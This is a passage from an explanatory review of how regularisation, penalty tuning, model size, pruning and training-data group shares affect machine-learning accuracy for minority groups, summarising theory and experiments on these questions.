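Dividing by the variance makes the estimated coefficients noisier. Some extra shrinkage for rare features is reasonable, because fewer cases carry information about them. The coefficient of a feature present in a tenth of cases has a chance error about 1.7 times as large as that of a feature present in half. Without rescaling, however, an L1 penalty requires the rarer feature's effect to be 2.8 times as large to receive a nonzero coefficient. Standardising the features lowers this ratio to about 1.7, so the extra shrinkage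 matches the extra uncertainty.

These formulas assume that the features are uncorrelated, which is almost never true in practice. Larsson and Wallin report that, in their experiments, the pattern extends to a much wider range of designs.

### Trees and other limits on size

A decision tree asks a series of questions that split the cases into smaller and smaller sets, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome in each leaf. To avoid overfitting, developers often allow a split only if it lowers the average squared error by at least some amount t. Suppose a question divides a group with share p into two equal halves, whose average outcomes differ by d. Each half's average is d/2 away from the group's average, so the split lowers squared error by d²/4 per member of the group. Over the whole population, the reduction is

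p × d² / 4

With d = 1 and t = 0.05, the gain from the split is 0.225 in a group that makes up 90% of the data and 0.025 in a group that makes up 10%. The tree includes the first split but not the second, although each would help the members of its group equally.

Because the reduction depends on the square of the difference d, a split inside the 10% group needs a d three times as large as a split inside the 90% group to pass the same test. A learner with a capped number of leaves or features also ranks candidates by group share times squared effect. With an L1 penalty and no rescaling, the minority's effect has to be nine times as large as the majority's.

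Developers may also set a minimum number of cases per leaf. With a minimum of 60, a tree can divide a majority of 900 people into up to 15 leaves but cannot divide a minority of 100.

### Choosing the penalty by average error

Developers usually choose the strength of a penalty by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest average error on a *validation set*, a set of cases held back from training. Each group's share of the data therefore affects the model twice, first when it is fitted and again when the developer picks the penalty.

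Suppose a light penalty keeps the minority's feature, with g = 0.5, but also lets the model fit chance patterns that add 0.04 to everyone's risk. A strong penalty removes both. Losing the feature adds 0.25 to the risk of a 10% minority but only 0.025 to the average, so the strong penalty has the lower average risk, by 0.015, and is chosen on the validation set. Compared with the light penalty, it lowers the majority's risk by 0.04 and raises the minority's by 0.21. The light penalty would be chosen only if the minority's share were above 16%. A larger validation set would not change the choice, because it would only measure the same two averages more precisely.

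### Training time

Most large models have no formula for the best coefficients. Instead, *gradient descent* starts from an initial setting and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the feature that only one group uses, the speed at which c moves towards g is p × (g − c). If c starts at zero, then after a training time t, which is the number of steps multiplied by their size, it has reached

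c(t) = g × (1 − e^(−p × t))

By t = 5.1, the coefficient for a 90% group has reached 99% of its true value, and the coefficient for a 10% group 40%. The smaller group needs nine times as long to reach 99%. Stopping early therefore works much like a ridge penalty of strength 1/t, even if the developer added none. The table shows how much of a true effect of 0.5 remains in each case, without rescaling.

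| Group share | L1 penalty, k = 0.05 | Ridge penalty, k = 0.1 | Training stopped at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

### Why training tends to reach the majority's solution first

Bachoc and colleagues extend this reasoning to neural networks. L₁ is the majority's part of the training loss and L₀ is the minority's. At a minimum of L₁, the slope of L₁ is zero, so any slope in the total loss comes from the minority. Suppose the slope and curvature of L₀ are at most a small number τ, and the curvature of L₁ near its minimum is at least δ. Moving a distance of about τ/δ then changes the slope of L₁ enough to cancel the minority's slope. The theorem guarantees that each minimum of L₁ has a matching minimum of the total loss within 4τ/δ of it. In linear regression,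 the distance is small if the minority has few members or if its features vary little compared with the majority's.

The same assumptions explain the order of learning. Except in small regions around the majority's solutions, any small step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss. Such a step can raise the minority's loss, and for linear regression Bachoc and colleagues prove that this can happen throughout a large region. From a random starting point, most of the training path therefore goes towards fitting the majority.

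Gradient descent takes many steps to cover the short last part of the path. In one of their examples, the model has a single parameter x, the majority loss is L₁ = x²/2 and the minority loss is L₀ = 0.01 × (x − 1)²/2. The majority loss is lowest at x = 0, the minority loss at x = 1 and the total loss at x = 0.0099. Starting from −2 with steps of size 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach 0, which is 99.5% of the way to the final value. It then needs about 450 more steps to cover 99% of the remaining distance.

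Those extra steps would reduce the minority's loss by only about 2%, because the final value is still almost the majority's. Longer training can greatly reduce the minority's loss only if the model can fit both groups' patterns, as neural networks often can. Bachoc and colleagues trained a network to tell cars from trucks, after removing most of the car pictures so that cars made up about 3% of the data. They trained it first on the trucks alone and then on all the remaining data. The second stage changed the network's weights by only 0.6% of their overall size, yet took an average of 469 epochs, or passes through the training data.

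The theory assumes that the loss surface curves in every direction wherever its slope is zero. Very large networks may need a small ridge penalty to meet this assumption. The lower bound on the extra training time applies to an "unlucky" training path that passes exactly through the majority's solution. With a random start, the network reached 99% accuracy on cars in 140 epochs, compared with 600 on the unlucky path. But it reached 99% overall in only 100 epochs, so a developer who watched only overall accuracy would have stopped training too soon for the cars.

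### How much extra training the smaller group needs

Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay on several data sets by recording when training accuracy reached 90% overall and when it reached 90% for the smaller group. The table gives the extra time the smaller group took, as a percentage of the time overall accuracy took. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the ranges cover seven types of network.

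| Data | Smaller group | Share of training data | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One class, cut to 50 pictures | 0.1%, constructed | 145% to 450% |
| CIFAR-10 | One class, cut to 500 pictures | 1.1%, constructed | 86% to 275% |
| CIFAR-10 | One class, cut to 1,500 pictures | 3.2%, constructed | 64% to 166% |
| CIFAR-10 | One class, cut to 4,000 pictures | 8.2%, constructed | 0% |
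| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | Bluish pictures | About 3%, natural | 45% |
| Adult (census records) | High-income women | 3%, natural | 416% |

Larger networks generally had shorter delays. With 50 pictures in the smallest class, a network with about half a million parameters needed 450% extra training, while one with 42 million needed 145%. The delay persisted with AdamW, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, and ranged from 220% to 465%.

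These figures combine the effect of a group's small size with the effect of its members all having the same label. In CIFAR-10 the group is a class, so the network has to learn to give an answer that is rarely correct in training. The census group contains only women with high incomes, so a model that predicted low incomes for all women would be wrong about every member. The satellite task was to tell rivers from highways, and colour alone defined the group. The delay in this task was far shorter, at 45%, but this result comes from one type of network and three training runs.

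A group can also catch up on the training data without catching up on new cases. In a further test on the census records, Bachoc and colleagues used XGBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many small trees. As they added trees, training accuracy for high-income women rose from 55% to 85%. On new cases it rose from 53% to 60% early on and then stayed there, while overall accuracy slipped from 86.8% to 85.8%. The extra trees mostly memorised individual women. In the CIFAR-10 networks, by contrast, the small class later caught up on new pictures as well.

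### When the smaller group leads

A model does not always learn the majority group first. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly how two groups' losses change during training in a simplified case. Each group is a round cluster of points in a space with very many dimensions, and has its own linear rule for labelling points plus or minus one. A single linear model learns both groups from a stream of new cases, using squared loss.

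If the clusters have the same centre, the group with more varied features improves faster at first, almost regardless of its share. When the two rules are similar, the ratio of the initial speeds is close to the ratio of the groups' standard deviations. Group shares matter later in training, and with small steps the model ends up closer to the rule of the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation. A minority with more varied features can therefore improve faster at first but fall behind by the end. In the linear models of the previous section, the weight was share times variance. It differs here because the labels are only plus or minus one and do not grow with the features.

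If the clusters have different centres, another phase can precede these two. Most members of a cluster may have the same label, so the model can make quick progress just by telling the clusters apart. This favours the larger and tighter cluster. In one example, the groups had shares of 75% and 25%, with variances of 0.1 and 0.5. The larger group led first, then the smaller group overtook it, and then the larger group regained the lead. The final order matches the products of share and standard deviation, which are 0.24 for the larger group and 0.18 for the smaller.

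Jain and colleagues found similar reversals in small neural networks trained on images, where they chose each group's share of the data. In one test, a network had to detect whether handwritten digits were rotated. One group made up 10% of the images, but its pixel values were five times as large. The network did better on this group at first and worse later. On CIFAR-10, changing the groups' shares made almost no difference until late in training.

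This is consistent with the theorem of Bachoc and colleagues, which assumes that the minority's loss has little slope or curvature anywhere. A small group with highly varied features can violate that assumption. The gap between groups early in training is then a poor predictor of the final gap, and may even have the opposite sign.

### Gaps between groups of equal size

Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, study a fully trained linear classifier with a ridge penalty on similar clusters. They find that even when the groups have equal shares of the data, accuracy differs whenever one cluster is more spread out than the other. A group with only 10% of the data can have higher accuracy than the other 90% if its cluster is tight enough.

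This seems to conflict with the analysis by Jain and colleagues, in which varied groups have an advantage. The results probably differ because the clusters have different centres here. A tight cluster away from the dividing line between the two labels has mostly one label, so it is easy to classify from few examples, while a spread-out cluster straddles the line. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues apply this point to drug trials in which women are fewer and more varied than men. They argue that a model might then need more women than men in the data to be equally accurate for both.

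A gap can also appear without a conflict between groups, when a single rule is correct for everyone. If the groups differ in size and the labels are correlated with group membership, the classifier may fail to find that rule, particularly when data are scarce.

Sharing a model can help the smaller group. When the two rules are similar enough, joint training gives that group higher accuracy than a model trained only on its own data, unless the whole data set is very small. The larger group also benefits when there is a moderate amount of data, but not when data are plentiful.

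These results rely on the *replica method*, a technique from statistical physics that does not provide a rigorous proof, although simulations matched its predictions. The model also covers only linear classifiers and ignores all correlations between features except those that come from the clusters.

### Comparing joint and separate training

A gap under joint training may exist simply because one group is harder to learn. To isolate the effect of sharing a model, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare it with the gap that remains when each group has its own model:

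amplification = gap between the groups' risks under joint training / gap under separate training

If separate models have risks of 0.10 and 0.15 for two groups, and a joint model has risks of 0.12 and 0.27, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.15, a ratio of 3. A ratio below 1 means that sharing narrows the gap. Risk is the squared distance from the true relationship, so noise in the outcomes affects it only by causing errors in the fitted model.

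Subramonian and colleagues derive this ratio for ridge regression with two groups. Each group has normally distributed features, its own true coefficients and its own noise level. In a second version, the features first pass through a random linear layer, whose width stands for the number of parameters in a neural network. The formulas are exact in the limit where the numbers of cases, features and parameters all grow in fixed proportion.

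In the first version, with equal group shares and almost no penalty, the ratio was above 1 at every proportion of features to cases examined. It was particularly high when the number of features equalled the number of cases, and when there were far more cases than features. The second result is partly due to the measure itself, because with plentiful data separate models are nearly perfect for both groups, so the ratio's denominator is close to zero. In the two-slope example, where data are unlimited, the ratio would be infinite.

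The second version shows how the ratio depends on the penalty. Subramonian and colleagues set the number of features to three quarters of the number of cases and treated training for a time t as a ridge penalty of 1/t. They cite a proof that the risk from stopping early is at most 1.69 times the risk under the matching penalty. With a heavy penalty or very short training, the ratio was always close to 1. As the penalty weakened or training continued, the outcome depended on model size:

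- With more parameters than cases, the ratio rose above 1 and levelled off.
- With fewer parameters than cases, it fell below 1 and levelled off.
- With nearly equal numbers, it first fell below 1 and then rose above it.

An intermediate penalty or stopping time does better than both extremes only in the third case, so the finding that there may be an optimal amount of regularisation applies quite narrowly.

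A ratio of 1 is also a weak goal, because a heavy enough penalty makes every model predict close to zero for everyone. The joint and separate gaps then match because no model has learned anything. Subramonian and colleagues therefore recommend weighing amplification against overall validation error when choosing a penalty.

In their image experiment, sharing one network between groups helped. They coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, so that the groups were equal in size and followed the same rule, then mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour had a large gap between them, because the green data was much worse. A network trained on both colours had a small gap, because it could learn the rule from the cleaner red digits and apply it to the green ones.

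The theory assumes that features are normally distributed and that the two groups' features vary along the same set of directions, though by different amounts. The random layer is linear, so it cannot capture everything a real neural network does.

### When more parameters help the minority

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, study the minority group's own error instead of the gap between groups. Their model is a network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. The groups have identical feature distributions but different linear relationships to the outcome. Training uses effectively no regularisation penalty, and where many solutions fit the training data perfectly, it finds the one with the smallest coefficients.

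Maity and colleagues derived an exact formula for the minority's squared error and plotted it. In the plots, once there were more parameters than cases, adding more parameters either reduced the error or left it unchanged. This was true for every group share and every angle between the two groups' coefficients that they tried, even when the coefficients pointed in opposite directions. They did not prove that the trend always holds.

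The improvement is also limited, because the features reveal nothing about group membership. The minority's error was larger when the majority's share was larger or the groups' relationships differed more. Maity and colleagues call identical features the worst case for the minority, because a large model could otherwise use differences in features to treat the groups separately.

The result does not hold for every kind of model. In a plain linear model with little noise, adding parameters beyond the number of cases increased the minority's error. In a classification version of the random network, more parameters reduced the minority's error if the angle between the groups' coefficients was less than 90 degrees, and increased it if the angle was greater. The majority's error fell either way.

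Subramonian and colleagues describe another exception, in which some features vary only within the minority. For certain ratios of features to cases, the minority's error levels off above the majority's, and making the model larger doesn't close the gap. The gap is wider when the minority-only features make up more of the total.

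## Controlled experiments on model size, regularisation and group shares

Theoretical results on whether larger models help small groups are mixed, and they depend on assumptions that are hard to check in real data. So researchers have also run experiments in which they change one factor, such as network size or a group's share of the training data, and measure the model's performance on each group separately.

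### Equal groups of unequal difficulty

A shared model can serve a group worse even when that group isn't small. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, built an example from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures sorted into broad categories such as flowers and carnivores. They measured how well ResNet-18, a standard image network, could tell each pair of categories apart. It was most accurate at distinguishing flowers from aquatic mammals, and least accurate at distinguishing medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They then combined these two pairs into one yes-or-no task, with one category from each pair under each label, so that the easy group and the hard group had the same size and the same mix of labels.

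Over ten runs, the network learned to classify every training picture correctly in both groups, though it took longer to learn the hard group. On new pictures, the gap between the groups peaked after a few steps of training, narrowed slightly and then persisted. It was wider than the gap between two networks each trained on one group alone, the comparison that Subramonian and colleagues later used in their theory. Bell and Sagun attribute the extra gap to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to fit simple patterns before complex ones.

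The contrast is extreme because they took the easiest and hardest of all the pairs. But in two sets of real photographs, they also found wider gaps than expected from separate training: between racial groups when a network estimated people's ages, and between household income levels when it recognised objects in the home. The size of the effect varied with the type of network, the number of parameters and the training time.

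Inspecting the data would not have revealed which group was hard. When Bell and Sagun ranked the pairs by difficulty for other types of model, the rankings agreed only partly. The distance between two categories' average pictures explained about 6% of the variation in difficulty. A minority group could therefore lose accuracy both because it is small and because it is hard to classify, and the accuracy gap alone would not show how much each contributed.

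### Larger networks and misleading features

The best-known evidence that large networks can harm small groups comes from a different situation, in which the training data contain a *spurious correlation*, meaning that a feature usually accompanies the label but has nothing to do with what the label means. In Waterbirds, a constructed data set, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair is much rarer among men than among women, so a network can use a person's sex as a clue to hair colour.

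Unlike the two slopes, these groups are not in conflict, because a network that relied only on the bird, or only on the hair, could serve everyone. The minority consists of cases where the clue is misleading, such as waterbirds on land or blond men.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied model size on both data sets, weighting the training examples so that each group had the same total influence on the loss, whatever its share of the data. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of new pictures in its worst group. As the network grew, average error fell, but worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, where they fitted a simple classifier to random combinations of image features, worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with only 90 combinations. In models large enough to fit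 every training picture, it never fell below 42.4%.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much each solution requires a model to memorise. Suppose that 300 of 3,000 bird pictures have the unusual background, and that the bird's shape is misleading in 450, spread evenly over the groups. A large network can fit all the training pictures by using the background and memorising 300 exceptions, or by using the shape and memorising 450. Training tends towards the solution with fewer exceptions, which fails on new birds with unusual backgrounds. A small network can't memorise either set of exceptions. With equal weight per group, the 300 unusual pictures make up half the loss, so using the background would give a weighted error of 50%. The small network therefore learns the shape, which gives a weighted error of 15%.

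They tested this account on simulated data with 3,000 cases, 90% in the majority, and a misleading feature that was much less noisy than the real one. The worst group's error was 28.5% with the best small model and about 55% with very large ones. A large model had the lowest worst-group error when they either replaced the misleading feature with pure noise or made the groups equal in size. Larger models increased the worst group's error only if the majority was big enough and the misleading feature informative enough.

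The small networks did well on the worst group only because Sagawa and colleagues had reweighted the groups. Under ordinary training, the worst group did badly at every network size. People often cite this work as proof that bigger networks are worse for minorities, but it supports that claim only for training with reweighted groups.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) varied model size under ordinary training on seven image data sets. Moving from ResNet-18 to the much deeper ResNet-101 changed worst-group accuracy by −0.4 to +2.0 points on the six data sets that show people or skin conditions. On the seventh, Waterbirds, it rose from 84.2% to 88.5%. For the skin data, the measure is not accuracy but how reliably the model ranks malignant cases above benign ones.

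Tan and colleagues defined the groups differently from Sagawa and colleagues, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. They divided Waterbirds by background only, so their land group mixes waterbirds on land, the hardest pictures, with landbirds on land, which are easy. Accuracy in that group can rise without improving for waterbirds on land. Even ResNet-18 is also probably large enough to memorise a data set of this size, so their comparison leaves out the small models that did best in the earlier study.

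### Scale in vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from pictures and captions, mostly collected from the web, and can then match a new picture to a description without further training. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 of these models, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. They measured overall accuracy on ImageNet, then used CelebA to test the models with one misleading clue and UrbanCars to test them with two. Each UrbanCars picture combines a town or country car with a town or country background and an object such as a traffic light or a cow.

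Larger models were usually more accurate on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy (1 would mean that the larger model is always more accurate, and 0 that size and accuracy are unrelated). The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. Within UrbanCars, the benefit of size shrank as more clues were misleading, while the benefit of more training data did not.

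| Clues that conflict with the type of car | Correlation of accuracy with model size | Correlation of accuracy with amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Nearby object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models may be better at using context, which helps only when the context fits the car. But these models differ in many ways besides size. Sarridis and colleagues therefore selected 11 sets of models that shared a design, training data and image settings and differed only in size. Pairing each smaller model with every larger one in its set gave 26 comparisons. On average, the larger model was 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

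The last figure is less reliable than it looks. Twelve of the UrbanCars comparisons favoured the larger model and thirteen the smaller, often by large margins. In one set of models, accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0%, then 78.4% as size increased. The average fall comes entirely from five sets trained on WebLI, a Google data set. In each of these, the largest model did worse than the smallest. In the other six sets, the published figures give an average gain of about 1.5 points. Rewording the descriptions also raised the overall correlation from 0.05 to 0.19. The evidence supports the claim that size is an unreliable remedy for misleading clues, but it is weak evidence that larger models make the problem worse.

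Better training data might help more. Models trained on one carefully filtered set of about two billion images averaged 78.7% accuracy on their worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, although the averages cover different model designs. Models trained on filtered and unfiltered sets of about a billion images each both averaged 62.0%.

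Tan and colleagues tested much larger models of a related kind, which answer questions about pictures and have up to 109 billion parameters. Averaged over five data sets, the largest model in each of the four families had worst-group accuracy 0.7 to 12.8 points higher than the smallest. The gap between groups narrowed in two families but widened in the other two, where measuring only the gap would have shown no benefit from size.

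### Why the results on size conflict

The disagreement is therefore partly about what to measure. A larger model can raise every group's accuracy and still widen the gap between them. Researchers who define groups by one attribute can also miss failures that appear when they combine attributes, as with waterbirds on land.

A larger model can help when a small one is too simple to represent what a group needs, as in the theorem of Singh and colleagues. But if a small model already represents the right rule and reweighting forces it to use that rule, a larger one can memorise the exceptions instead. Maity and colleagues found that extra parameters reduced the minority's error or left it unchanged. This doesn't contradict the harm that Sagawa and colleagues found, because Maity and colleagues studied ordinary training without a misleading feature.

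Ordinary training also favours the use of misleading features in models of any size. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on such a feature and average loss on new cases from the same population. Using the feature can improve average predictions as long as it remains correlated with the label. A representative sample preserves that correlation, so a larger model can generally get closer to the lowest average loss without abandoning the feature.

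### Removing weights from a trained network

Developers often shrink a trained network so that it can run on a phone or another small device. One method, *pruning*, sets most of the network's weights to zero, usually the smallest ones. Overall accuracy can drop surprisingly little, so pruning is a good way to test whether an average can hide larger losses for some groups.

Hooker and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, pruned a network that detects blond hair in CelebA, keeping the groups' natural shares in the dataset. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate (other hair classified as blond) rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women.

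Those percentages are relative to very different starting points. Before pruning, the false positive rate was 0.93% for men and 4.12% for women. It rose by about 0.5 points for men and 0.3 for women, and remained far lower for men. Overall error rates rose by about 24.5% for both. The difference by age is more persuasive. False positives rose from 3.2% to about 4.3% among older people, but only from 2.6% to 2.7% among younger people.

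Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, trace such differences to two properties of a group. One is the size of its gradient, which measures how steeply the group's loss changes as the weights change. In the two-slope example, a small shift away from the pooled slope changes the minority's risk about nine times as much as the majority's, and pruning shifts a network's weights in a similar way. The other property is how close the group's members lie to the line between the two labels, because a small change can push them across it.

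*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that developers can prune up to 90% of a network's weights without making it more biased, if they choose which to remove from across the whole network and then train it further. Hooker and colleagues had found larger disparities at every level of pruning they tried, so the method probably matters as much as the amount. *Quantisation*, which keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer digits, seems safer than pruning. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a review, reports that quantisation affected individual classes much less in earlier experiments.

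### Tests of weight decay

A penalty shrinks weights during training, whereas pruning removes them afterwards. For neural networks, developers usually call the penalty *weight decay*, and its standard form, L2, is the ridge penalty from the previous section. The formulas there predict that a penalty harms a small group more than a large one. Tan and colleagues compared L2 decay, L1 decay and no decay, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, averaged over five runs. For the two skin-image datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, it instead gives a score for how well the model ranks malignant cases above benign ones.

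| Data set | Smaller group's share | No decay | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 42% | 83.7 | 83.8 | 83.7 |
| UTKFace | 42% | 91.9 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| FairFace | 47% | 66.7 | 66.3 | 66.1 |
| Facet | 24% | 64.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 |
| HAM10000 | 29% | 84.9 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Fitz17k | 48% | 88.3 | 88.4 | 79.8 |
| Waterbirds | 26%, constructed | 83.4 | 84.2 | 76.8 |

L2 decay made almost no difference to the worst group. The largest change was 0.8 points, on Waterbirds, and none clearly exceeded the variation between runs. L1 decay made performance much worse for every group on two data sets. On Fitz17k the overall score fell from 89.7 with L2 to 82.3 with L1, and the gap between lighter and darker skin grew from 2.9 to 4.7 points. On Waterbirds the overall score fell from 85.6% to 77.5%, while the gap narrowed from 2.9 to 1.3 points. A developer who looked only at the Waterbirds gap would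 have mistaken this levelling down for an improvement.

These results hardly test the prediction about small groups, because no group was very small and the L2 penalties were weak. At 0.01, the strongest L2 penalty Tan and colleagues tried, a group with a 24% share keeps 96% of its coefficient by the ridge formula, and a group with a 76% share keeps 99%. A group with a 1% share would keep only half. At the same nominal setting, L1 decay pushes a weight of 0.01 toward zero a hundred times as hard as L2 does, which may be why only L1 caused visible harm.

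Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, trained a three-billion-parameter language model to label messages between patients and clinicians. The groups were nine kinds of message in their natural proportions, from 26 examples of the rarest to 930 of the most common. Increasing weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the loss on held-back messages in all nine groups, by between 0.016 and 0.068. The rarest group had one of the largest reductions, but the second most common group had the largest. The range of losses across groups shrank by a third, from 0.12 to 0.08, although the paper describes this as "roughly halving".

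This experiment is limited evidence about ordinary training, because Fodeh and colleagues used a method that gives extra weight to groups with persistently high loss. In the ridge formula, how much the penalty shrinks a group's coefficients depends on the group's weight in the loss, which normally equals its share of the data. Raising that weight reduces the shrinkage. The penalty can also make the model less likely to memorise a few heavily weighted examples. Sagawa and colleagues saw the same pattern with reweighting, where a stronger L2 penalty reduced worst-group error in large models but had little effect in small ones.

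The decay was also weaker than the tenfold increase suggests. With the published learning rate, batch size and number of training sentences, the stronger setting would shrink a weight by at most about 2.5% over the whole run. It's surprising that such a small change would lower some losses by a fifth, and variation between runs may account for part of the result.

A proper test of the prediction would use ordinary training and a small group with a feature of its own, and strengthen the penalty step by step. The closest evidence so far comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that calibration by group got worse as they strengthened the penalty on a logistic regression. In large networks with light L2 decay, memorisation looks like the greater danger for small groups.

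### A power law for group loss

Group shares are easier to vary than model size, because a researcher can simply leave out some of the data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for the result. If a training set has n cases, m of them from a particular group, then that group's loss is roughly

loss = A / mᵃ + B / nᵇ + C

The first term falls as the group's own examples increase. The second falls with examples from any group, because some of what a model learns applies to all groups. C is the loss that remains with unlimited data. A, B and C can differ between groups, and the exponents a and b set how fast the returns diminish. For separate models, B is zero. The formula applies only above some minimum number of examples from each group.

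It has an unexpected consequence for representative samples. Suppose the total size of the training set is fixed and all groups have the same constants. The shares that minimise *average* loss over the population are then proportional to

(population share)^(1/(a + 1))

Because this exponent is below 1, the best training set contains a larger share of the minority than the population does. With a = 1, the best training set for a population split 90/10 is split 75/25. With 10,000 cases and A = 100, the first term in a representative sample is 0.011 for the majority and 0.100 for the minority, or 0.020 on average. With the 75/25 split, the terms are 0.013 and 0.040, and the average falls to 0.016 because an extra example lowers the term more in a group that has few examples.

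Rolf and colleagues report that the formula describes the main trends in their experiments, and that a small first sample can guide later data collection. The composition of the data affected performance more consistently than giving small groups extra weight did.

Under the formula, extra data from one group can never increase another group's loss, so the formula accounts for scarce data but not for conflict between groups. In the two-slope example, training on a 75/25 split without correcting the weights would move the pooled slope from 0.92 to 0.80. The minority's excess risk would fall from 0.52 to 0.36, but the average excess risk would rise from 0.058 to 0.072. Whether oversampling a minority improves average accuracy therefore depends on whether the groups follow roughly the same rule.

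### When a group's share makes a difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues varied group shares in chest X-rays, pictures of skin lesions, online comments and coloured handwritten digits. For each kind of data, they trained a model on a random part of the data, then retrained its last layer on 11 data sets of equal size, in which one group's share ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They repeated this for many ways of dividing the data in two, such as by age, sex, type of image or year, with nine runs for each.

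Straight lines fitted to each group's accuracy against its share of the training data had slopes from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by about 14 points as the group's share goes from 0% to 100%. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its retraining data included any. The skin model was almost 10 points less accurate on pictures from one source if it had trained on none from that source. Alloula and colleagues also tried power laws like that of Rolf and colleagues, but small changes in the data altered the fitted curves too much for the curves to be useful.

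The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Groups that were rare in the original data often gained nothing. X-rays of patients with medical support devices, for example, made up less than a fifth of the original data, but increasing their share brought no improvement. Groups with low initial accuracy or an uneven mix of labels did not reliably benefit either.

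Alloula and colleagues propose instead that shares matter when the network represents the groups separately. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and the last layer predicts the label from those numbers. If healthy lungs have the same range of representations in men and women, and diseased lungs do too, what the last layer learns from men also works for women. If the two groups' representations lie far apart, the last layer learns little about one group from examples of the other.

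In the coloured-digit experiment, the task was to tell odd numbers from even ones. Colour is irrelevant to this, so a network trained only on green digits can handle red ones, and changing the share of red digits had almost no effect. But to recognise odd numbers, a network has to tell the digits apart, and learning that 1 and 3 are odd doesn't help it classify 7. Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply when that group became rare in retraining. Dividing the data by colour or by low and high digits gave the same mix of labels, starting accuracy and original shares, so none of these could explain the difference.

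They measured separation by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups give to any set of representations. It runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups that never overlap, and they calculated it among cases with the same label. If the distance is at most ε, they prove for two versions of the last layer that

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

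With a distance of 0.03 and a one-point change in overall accuracy, for example, no group's accuracy can change by more than seven points. The argument holds if the label is equally common in both groups. Otherwise, a new last layer might gain accuracy on sick people and lose it on healthy ones, which would affect the groups differently even if their representations matched.

The theorem also shows only that low separation limits the effect of group shares, not that high separation guarantees an effect. The evidence for an effect at high separation is experimental. In all the real data sets, greater separation went with greater sensitivity to group shares. This held when the whole network was retrained or trained from scratch, where the effects were up to ten times as large. In a direct test, adding a penalty reduced separation by about 13%, and the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. This supports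 a causal link, though the slope was already tiny.

Two groups can be separated among people with the same label for two reasons that call for different remedies, and the distance alone does not show which applies. In the SAT example, there would be a distance between successful students in the two groups, but more minority data would help the minority only by moving the single cutoff, which would harm the majority. The low and high digits are also separate, but one network can learn both, and more data on one need not harm the other.

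### What constructed groups can show

Constructing a group lets researchers identify a cause. When Sagawa and colleagues removed the misleading feature, the harm from larger models disappeared, so no other difference between the groups could have caused it. Natural groups usually differ in several ways at once, including how noisy their outcomes are and how reliable their labels are.

Such experiments cannot show how often the cause operates in real populations, because researchers tend to choose cases in which they expect an effect. Bell and Sagun picked the two most different pairs of categories. Tan and colleagues used natural groups but concentrated on attributes that already showed clear disparities. They also found that many remedies improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds but were less successful on data about people. They warn that Waterbirds may make the problem look easier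 than it is.

Alloula and colleagues' results for natural groups suggest that demographic divisions may often matter less than technical ones. How an image was taken generally separated the representations more than age, sex or ethnicity did. When the team retrained two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or ethnicity had little effect, while balancing it by the angle or type of X-ray raised average group accuracy by two or three points.

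But the experiments kept the total amount of data fixed, so every added example from one group replaced an example from the other. They did not test what happens when a hospital collects more scans from a small group without discarding any. The result also depends on how researchers define the groups. A model may be insensitive to the balance between white and non-white patients and still need more data from one ethnic group within the non-white category.

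## Studies of real populations: poor fit, scarce data or unpredictable outcomes

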